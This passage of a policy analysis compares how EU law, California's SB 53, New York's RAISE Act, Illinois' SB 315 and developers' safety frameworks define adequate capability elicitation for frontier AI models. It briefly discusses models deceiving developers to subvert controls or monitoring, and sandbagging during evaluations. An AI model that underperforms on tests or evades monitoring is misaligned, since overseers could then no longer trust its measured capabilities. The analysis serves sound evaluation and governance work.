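European security law uses the same phrase but imposes a weaker duty. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take the state of the art into account when they choose security measures, along with the cost, the risk and the nature of the processing. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and digital services, likewise requires them to consider the state of the art and the cost of implementation, among other factors. An organisation can sometimes comply with either law while using something less advanced, whereas Appendix 3.2 sets the state of the art as a minimum.

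Schmitz wrote about the GDPR and the first NIS Directive, which NIS2 has since replaced. She treats "state of the art" as an objective standard, set by the most effective methods generally available, regardless of the individual company's means. High costs may justify a departure from that standard, but they don't lower it.

German IT security law does not define "state of the art", so TeleTrusT (2023), Germany's IT security industry association, published a guideline that rates individual measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. It aims to issue a new version every two years. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) describes the guideline as not legally binding, but auditors, purchasers and supervisory authorities often refer to it. Guidelines on elicitation could gain similar influence without any legislator adopting them.

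That approach would have risks. Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in getting their own best practice approved, which may fall short of the state of the art. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency approved a standard for the water sector in 2017, but according to TeleTrusT, it remained unclear what criteria either the industry or the agency had used. A two-year cycle would also be slow for AI. Tests following a guideline that had adopted AISI's earlier budget of 2.5 million tokens per task would have missed much of what later tests found at 50 million.

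### The development-risk defence

Product liability law is closer to the question of under-elicitation, because liability can depend on whether anyone could have discovered the problem at the time. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer can escape liability for a defect by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went into circulation did not allow anyone to discover it.

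In Case C-300/95 (1997), the European Commission complained that the British version of this defence let producers rely on what could be expected of others in their trade. The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint but held that producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of industry practice or what they themselves knew. That knowledge must, however, have been accessible. The court's Advocate General contrasted an English-language article in an international journal with a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer could hardly have been expected to find.

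A new directive, 2024/2853, will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps the defence, which member states may exclude in some cases. It also extends the relevant period for products that stay under the manufacturer's control after sale, for example through updates.

Both directives give injured people a claim for compensation over defective products. Neither sets a standard for testing AI models, and a model's dangerous ability may not be a defect in the directives' sense. The accessibility test is the useful part of the analogy because it sets a standard between an industry's usual practice and everything known anywhere.

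### "Best efforts" as a different kind of duty

Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which a party breaches if it doesn't achieve the outcome, from a duty of means, which it breaches only if it doesn't try properly. A moving company that promises to deliver a piano has a duty of result, while a doctor who treats an illness normally has a duty of means.

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a non-binding set of rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, state the distinction in Article 5.1.4. A party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. Article 5.1.5 lists factors for deciding which kind of duty a contract contains: how the parties worded the duty, the price and other terms, how uncertain the result normally is, and how far the other party can influence performance.

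English courts read "best endeavours" fairly strictly. In *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980), the Court of Appeal expected the party making the promise to take the steps that a prudent, determined and reasonable party would take if it wanted the result for itself. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the airport had promised its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost services. The same court held that the airport couldn't refuse flights outside normal hours simply because it lost money on them.

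American courts agree less on the meaning of "best efforts", and some take it to mean reasonable efforts. In the well-known case *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had promised its best efforts to sell another brand of beer. A federal appeals court held that the brewer didn't have to bankrupt itself, but that it breached the contract by putting its own profits first.

These are rules about contracts, so they apply to the Code only by analogy, and the Code uses "best efforts" for forecasting rather than elicitation. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring after release to check whether a risk is still acceptable, and "best efforts" to gather information for the provider's forecasts of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier. A softer duty makes sense for forecasts because they can be wrong however much work goes into them.

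The drafters could have used "best efforts" in Appendix 3.2 but didn't. A provider would therefore have difficulty arguing that sincere hard work was enough, for example if it had used an outdated scaffold.

Under the UNIDROIT factors, elicitation still looks like a duty of means rather than a duty of result, because nobody can be sure of finding everything a model can do. A provider that used state-of-the-art tests but missed an ability would probably not have breached the general duty. The requirement to match the elicitation ability of relevant misuse actors is closer to a duty of result, because testers either match it or they don't.

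### When a whole industry falls behind

In March 1928, a storm off New Jersey sank two of the coal barges that a pair of tugs were towing. Radio stations had broadcast weather warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that good receivers were cheap and that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

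Under settled American negligence law, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. Medicine is the main traditional exception, since courts have often let professional custom set the standard for doctors. AI developers might ask for similar deference, although they have no comparable licensing system or long professional tradition.

If every developer stopped elicitation at 10 million tokens, a claimant could cite *The T. J. Hooper* to argue that the whole industry had neglected a cheap precaution, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens never cost more than $60. To win, the claimant would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that better elicitation would have revealed the ability, and that the developer would then have acted in a way that prevented the harm. Signatories of the Code face a more direct rule, because its glossary already places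 the state of the art beyond what the industry accepts.

### How a dispute over a test might go

Suppose a provider tests a model in January with its usual scaffold. On 1 February a university group publishes the code for a much better scaffold. A competitor has already been using the same idea in secret for a year. On 1 March the provider releases the model, claiming that it can't carry out a certain kind of cyber attack. In June outsiders run the public scaffold on the model, and it carries out the attack. A regulator would have to reason by analogy from the older rules, except on the points that the Code settles.

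**Unpublished techniques.** The competitor's secret scaffold probably wouldn't count against the provider before 1 February, because the provider had no access to it. Schmitz similarly notes that a security tool may not be "available" in the strict sense if a single vendor offers it to competitors only on abusive terms. But if the provider had used a stronger private scaffold of its own to advertise the model's coding ability, it could hardly claim that the scaffold was unavailable for the safety test.

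Attackers' methods can count toward the state of the art even if no research paper describes them. The Code requires testers to match relevant misuse actors, and Measure 3.5 suggests that providers monitor public forums, software repositories and known malware. A provider would have a weak excuse for ignoring a technique that circulates openly among hackers.

The new scaffold appeared after the January tests ended but before the provider released the model. Under the 1985 product liability directive, the relevant knowledge is what was discoverable when the product went into circulation. The Code likewise requires a full assessment before release. The provider had about four weeks to try the scaffold, close to the 20 business days that the Code gives as an appropriate testing period, so a regulator could reasonably ask why it didn't. If the scaffold had appeared on 27 February, the criticism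 would be much weaker.

The duty continues after release. Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to consider the state of the art both when they design their data processing and while they carry it out. Separately, the Code can require a new assessment when evaluation methods improve materially. The provider should therefore have considered retesting well before June, even with a scaffold published in late February.

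The successful attack in June wouldn't by itself prove that the January tests were inadequate. The Court of Justice similarly held in Case C-340/21 (2023) that a successful hack doesn't on its own show that an organisation's data security measures were inappropriate.

Cost is a recognised consideration under the GDPR and NIS2. TeleTrusT adds that under German rules for critical infrastructure, the expense should not be disproportionate to the consequences of a failure. Appendix 3.2 doesn't mention cost, and the Code's proportionality principle relates the level of scrutiny to the level of risk. But the Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies where that is proportionate.

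A cost argument would probably not help a large provider much in this case. At AISI's highest recorded price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $60,000. The argument would be stronger for a small company that had to set up a new biology laboratory study for a minor update.

**Who has to prove adequacy.** Case C-340/21 settled that, under the GDPR, the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate. In product liability, the injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, while the producer has to prove the development-risk defence. The 2024 directive lets courts presume a defect in some circumstances, including when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

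Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate another adequate means of compliance. Signatories must be able to justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks. But to impose a fine, the Commission would probably have to prove the breach itself, as it does in competition cases. In the example, it would need evidence of what the provider knew about the new scaffold in February and why the provider didn't use it.

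## International commitments and US state laws

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta later declined to sign the EU's Code. The text of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), doesn't mention elicitation.

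Companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. This promise is hard to keep without elicitation, because a weak test can't measure that distance. But the text doesn't specify how much effort a company must put into elicitation. Its closest provision is a general promise to implement "current best practices", including internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Under the Code's definitions, best practice is the lower level, which the companies set themselves.

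The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the Group of Seven (G7) published in October 2023, doesn't mention elicitation either. It calls for internal and independent testers to use a combination of methods at several points before release. It also calls for developers to publish "details of the evaluations conducted" and keep records that make their decisions traceable. A company that followed this advice generously would disclose its scaffolds and token budgets, but a company could also claim to have followed it by publishing a list of benchmark names.

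The Seoul text had the larger effect on later law, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. Three US states have since required such frameworks from the largest developers.

### What the state laws require developers to publish

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share most of their structure. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU threshold). The table describes the laws as of October 2026.

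| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not in the act | Not in the act | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
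| Maximum penalty for breaching the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and, for each new model, a transparency report. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties. The transparency report, which can be a system card, includes summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

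The act does not require the report to state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use or whether the testers had a helpful-only version. A developer could probably comply by naming its tests and summarising the scores. SB 53 encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but expressly does not require them.

The word "elicit" appears in SB 53 only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Sandbagging in an ordinary biology test might therefore count as an incident, since that test is not designed to elicit deception. A developer could argue that a biology test is neither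 a control nor a form of monitoring.

New York's disclosure rules are nearly identical, but New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the amended text, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably use this power to make developers disclose their elicitation methods. A rule setting a minimum quality of testing would be harder to justify, because the office's power over new requirements concerns reporting and publication.

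New York's S. 6953-B, which the legislature passed in 2025, came much closer to an elicitation standard. It required a detailed testing procedure that covered whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. It also required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced those provisions with language modelled on California's.

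Illinois requires similar summaries in a machine-readable format meant to help others verify claims about models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The format will make the summaries easier to compare, but they will still lack any details the developer leaves out, such as a token budget.

### The framework as a binding promise

The three laws require a developer to comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't, but none of them sets a standard for how well the developer must test. In California today, a large developer breaks the law if its framework commits it to testing a helpful-only model with a competitive scaffold and it omits either one.

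The duty is therefore only as strict as the company's own wording. A promise to run every cyber task for up to 50 million tokens is easy to enforce, because anyone with the logs can check whether the testers kept it, while a vaguer promise to use "appropriate elicitation" is much harder to break.

Developers can also weaken their promises. In California and New York, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law requires the justification to be good or a regulator to approve it. A developer that found its elicitation promise too expensive could remove it before testing the next model, although critics could then compare the two versions.

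The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large. Late amendments to SB 53 reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

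### Could a false-statement rule reach a rule-out claim?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

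Suppose a system card states that a model cannot give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The testers stopped every run at 10 million tokens, while scores were still rising, and the card doesn't mention this. Six months later, outside researchers show that the model can give such help.

The statement concerns catastrophic risk if the help could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a model can't assist a human hacker might fall outside the definition, because it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight".

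The developer would probably argue that it had only given its opinion of the test results. In *Omnicare* (2015), a US securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's registration statement can still mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the company formed that opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A reader of a system card would likewise assume that the developer had tested the model properly before ruling out a capability. No court has to apply *Omnicare* to SB 53, but the reasoning fits an undisclosed token cap well.

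The exemption would then decide the case, and it requires the claim to have been reasonable as well as made in good faith. To judge reasonableness, a court would have to consider what competent testers would have done, and it could consult published guidelines, competitors' methods or even the EU Code. An external standard could enter state law indirectly this way, though only for developers that make strong claims. Internal messages in which an engineer warned that the cap was too low would make the state's case much easier. SB 53 protects employees responsible for these risks if they report suspected violations to the attorney general.

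A developer can reduce its exposure by claiming less, for example by writing "the model did not reach our threshold in these tests" instead of "the model cannot do this". That would be an improvement, since most tests can support only the first claim. The commentary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises the worse possibility that companies will avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. They must still summarise their assessments and results in the transparency report, but the concern is fair for interviews, blog posts and other voluntary publications.

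### What an auditor must judge

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year starting in 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying if that is later.

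The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The report covers the developer's substantial compliance or material deviations, its internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

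According to Morrison Foerster's account of SB 315, the audit checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. An auditor therefore has to examine elicitation only where the developer has made promises about it in its framework. If the developer promises to use 50 million tokens, the auditor can check the logs. If it promises to match a realistic attacker, the auditor has to judge who that attacker is and whether the tests were good enough, which is probably where the competence requirement matters most. If the framework doesn't mention elicitation, a developer could pass the audit with tests that specialists would call weak.

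Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026) noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside assessment. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, so the depth of testing would have depended largely on each body's own plan. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, which concerned the auditors' behaviour more than the quality of the tests they examined.

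The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, would give outside reviewers a broader task. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A verifier could hardly judge that without assessing the quality of the capability tests. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this requirement would cover about five companies. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

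Companies have also promised outside audits that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

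State law could still give the accord some indirect force. If a large developer wrote the audit promise into its framework, California could penalise it for breaking the promise. If a developer falsely claimed to have appointed an auditor, the claim could count as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### An external standard or a duty to keep promises

The EU Code holds a developer's elicitation to the state of the art, while the state laws hold it to the developer's own framework. Suppose one developer promises 50 million tokens per cyber task but stops at 30 million, while a competitor promises "appropriate" testing and stops at 5 million. Under SB 53, the first developer is in breach and the second probably isn't, although the first tested its model much more thoroughly. Under the Code, both would have to defend their tests as state of the art, which would be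 harder for the second.

The main argument for an external standard is that it doesn't penalize a company for making an ambitious promise, and it still applies when the whole industry tests too lightly. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what the state of the art is for a technology that changes within months. A regulator with few specialists may hesitate to overrule a developer's judgement on scaffolds or token budgets.

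A duty to keep promises is easier for a regulator to enforce, because an attorney general can show that a company skipped a promised test without having to define good elicitation. Developers also know their models best and can change their methods without waiting for a legislature, which matters because the field is unsettled. According to SB 53's findings, publication also helps build public trust and accountability. If customers, journalists and competitors read the frameworks, a vague promise may harm the developer even though it is legal.

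That last argument only works if people can tell a good promise from a poor one, and the state laws don't make this easy. New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" is the most promising remedy, especially if the state's new office writes rules on what counts as detail. Without such rules, a lawyer advising a developer in any of the three states has good reason to recommend putting fewer numbers in the framework.

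The two designs can also reinforce each other. A company that signs the Code commits to the EU that it will use state-of-the-art elicitation. If it repeats that commitment in its California framework, the state's attorney general can enforce it too.

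## Elicitation promises in developers' safety frameworks

The state laws hold large developers to their own safety frameworks, so whether weak testing is unlawful can depend on how a framework is worded. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, when the Seoul commitments were due.

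In most frameworks, the developer sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) and listed full elicitation of a model's capabilities among the recurring elements.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that resembled the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They were looking for precedents and did not assess whether any company complied. Five precedents might help show that a method is best practice in the Code's sense, but not that it is state of the art.

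### Anthropic starts with numbers

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was unusually specific. It called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and for a 6x buffer below the dangerous level of capability, according to the changelog in version 3.0 (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1% would be 10^24 operations, which an auditor could have checked from the logs.

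The buffer is measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. A model has gained 4x in effective compute if its performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have from four times the training compute. With a 6x buffer, the tests should give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

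The first version also required new tests after every fourfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could therefore grow fourfold before anyone tested it again, leaving only 1.5x of the 6x buffer (6 ÷ 4) to cover everything else, including any elicitation technique invented in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than 5x. If the gains multiplied, a 5x technique and a fourfold increase in scale would together make 20x, so the 6x buffer was probably too small to cover both kinds of progress at once.

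The policy also counted occasional successes. A model met the policy's threshold for autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping itself running without human help) if it had a pass rate of at least 10% on at least half of a set of tasks. Such a low pass rate makes sense when an attacker can try repeatedly. But testers need 29 independent attempts at a task to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model with exactly a 10% pass rate. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that the threshold was hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

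### Anthropic replaces the numbers with an attacker

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both figures. Version 2.0 required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to informally forecast how results might improve. The company explained in the changelog that specific methods can become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

Anthropic's experience had contributed to this change. It reported in a review of the policy's first year that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps systematically.

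Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation, and it argued that a quarterly schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The change is reasonable, since two careful evaluations a year may find more than four rushed ones. However, a technique can now be public for almost six months before Anthropic has to test a model with it.

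Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to demonstrate, before clearing a model, that researchers with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers" couldn't get sufficiently useful results from it on the relevant tasks. Anthropic assumed that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the model's weights (its numerical parameters), so it promised to test versions without safety mechanisms.

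The policy named scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting as resources such an attacker might have, but Anthropic promised only to "consider" how much they might improve performance. The minimum it committed to was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Someone who had stolen the weights could go further and train the model on the dangerous task itself. A test that met only the minimum would fall short of what a realistic attacker could do, so Anthropic would have needed other evidence to make up the difference.

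The allowance for future gains also required judgement. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Widely accessible techniques were those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or extensive custom infrastructure. The company therefore had to allow for improvements it could foresee, but not for surprises or for methods available only to a well-funded state programme. It also made some allowance for the possibility that, in the months after testing, someone would steal the model or modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products.

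Anthropic used a preliminary check to decide which models needed the full assessment. A model needed one if it had gained at least 4x in effective compute on automated tests, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. The second trigger used calendar time because Anthropic had no reliable way to measure those improvements. This was a useful precaution because a weak automated test could miss the first trigger without delaying the second. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment earlier.

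The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need approval from either.

### Version 3 drops the elicitation clause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the elicitation clause. Version 3.0 does not require testers to match a realistic attacker, remove safeguards or fine-tune the model. Its closest promise is to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

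One reason Anthropic gave was that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, so it preferred to require a strong overall argument for safety. Another was a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses may let less careful ones set the pace. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Semafor reported mainly on the second reason and on the end of the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

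The collective action argument may justify different rules about pausing, but it is a poor reason to test less thoroughly, because a developer can find out what its model can do whether or not its competitors do the same. The first reason is more relevant, though version 2.2 had already specified whom Anthropic had to match without prescribing particular tests.

Version 3 strengthened the policy in other ways. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with the results of its capability evaluations and the reasoning behind its conclusions, though it may redact sensitive details. Any outside reviewers it uses must understand how capability tests can mislead, and they comment publicly on the quality of the analysis. A reviewer could therefore criticise a low token budget even though the policy doesn't forbid one.

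However, outside review is required only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, a condition added in April 2026. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but elicitation is no longer one of the procedures the policy spells out.

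Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without restoring the clause, but one of the changes affects elicitation indirectly. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons describes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The threshold depends on whether the model could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists that such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Because the policy describes the attacker, a reviewer could argue that testers should have had comparable skill and resources.

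The legal consequences may be limited. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, so the Code's elicitation duty still applies to it. The company also says it addresses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. A regulator or critic would therefore have to check those frameworks too before concluding that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise.

### OpenAI narrows the role of fine-tuning

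In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it intended to evaluate the worst known case in each area of risk. It planned to test base models with tailored prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and without any safeguards. It would test again whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties testing more closely to the expected attacker. Testers should approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from the model. They use its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. Whether testers also fine-tune the model depends on the access attackers will have. OpenAI gives the example of a model whose weights it plans to release.

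Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that the company had dropped a promise to test fine-tuned models without listing this among its changes. OpenAI's approach makes some sense because an attacker who can reach a model only through a chatbot can't retrain it. But a thief who stole the weights could, so the approach is adequate only if OpenAI's security makes theft unlikely. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, testers were to assume that theft was possible, so the two companies could consider the same attacker and still run different tests.

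OpenAI is candid about future gains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the framework's description of any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capability. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account but doesn't say how far above the measured score the true capability could be, so two teams could accept the same lower bound and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe to release.

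The same post notes that OpenAI plans to combine cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". It welcomes the addition of sandbagging to a list of research categories and finds the new framework clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the safeguards sections generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

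OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision was meant to focus on the most important risks and give clearer guidance on evaluation. As a result, OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion risk before release under the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that it would rely on terms of service and monitoring instead. OpenAI also became willing to release models it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

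This made safeguards more important relative to capability scores. Under the old rule, OpenAI could not release a model whose score stayed high despite safeguards. Under the new rule, it can accept that a model is dangerous and argue that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI therefore has less reason to want a low capability score, although it still has to know what the safeguards must stop.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Code requires every signatory to assess. Regulation has therefore led OpenAI to cover a subject close to the one it removed in 2025.

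### Google DeepMind and four other developers

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early warning tests that would flag a model before it reached a dangerous level. It said it was still working to provide state-of-the-art elicitation.

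The second version, from February 2025, dropped both intervals. It says testers seek to give a model suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, so that the test reflects the systems people are likely to build with it. If progress makes the safety buffer too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the score that triggers an alert. This is more flexible than a fixed interval, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework when a test is overdue. The third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities covered and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

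The frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025 differ mainly in which meaning of "adequate" they adopt:

- Microsoft promises to fine-tune a model on the capability under test where this helps, and to extrapolate from the testers' resources to those of the relevant attackers.
- Meta prepares the tested version with the tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use.
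- Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what a model can do. This comes closest to requiring the true ceiling.
- xAI's August 2025 version relies partly on how often the model answers prohibited requests, and aims for fewer than one in twenty. That measures the model's refusals rather than its capabilities.

Amazon's promise is the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to check. Microsoft's is probably the most useful to an auditor, who could ask which attackers the company had in mind and how it extrapolated from its own testing budget to the attackers' budgets.

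The table compares the main terms in the frameworks of the three leading developers.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the test should match | Realistic attackers | No one in the testing rules, though thresholds describe attackers | The adversary in its threat model | Users who build systems with the model |
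| Models without safeguards | Yes | Not specified | Yes, with almost no refusals | Not specified |
| Fine-tuning | Basic fine-tuning as a minimum | Not specified | Depends on attackers' access | Not specified |
| Future elicitation gains | Headroom and informal forecasts | Plans for monitoring risk | Treats results as a lower bound | Alert before the dangerous level |
| Retesting | At 4x effective compute or six months | Risk Report every three to six months | New frontier models and significant changes | No fixed interval |
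| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, plus board and trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |

The early versions of all three companies' frameworks contained numbers for retesting or buffers, and later versions removed at least some of them. Anthropic's explanation that fixed methods go out of date is plausible for the whole industry, but a company could update an outdated number instead of deleting it. Anthropic, for example, could have raised the 1% figure or published a new one with each model.

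### Setting an allowance for future gains

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for developers that want to comply with the EU Code, suggests that they might base the Code's allowance for under-elicitation on "historical precedent". A developer could do this by retesting old models with new techniques and recording how much their scores rise.

Suppose six months of better elicitation increased the length of tasks that a developer's last four models could complete by factors of 1.5, 2, 2 and 3. The developer might then set a margin of at least 3x for its next model. Four cases are a small sample, and the next elicitation technique could produce a much larger gain than the previous ones. But the margin would be based on evidence, and outsiders could check the calculation.

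METR's example also includes elicitation in the threshold. Its cyber tier begins when an "elicited" model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer using this wording would have to show that it had elicited the model properly before placing it below the tier, and couldn't rely on the failure of a badly configured version.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before the model receives new tools. The November 2025 revision adds a full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months, subject to the Code's exceptions. It also gives external evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards. These terms are stricter than most of those in the table, but METR warns that it doesn't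 consider the text state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, so copying it would not show that a developer had met the Code's standard.

### Acting as though a model is dangerous

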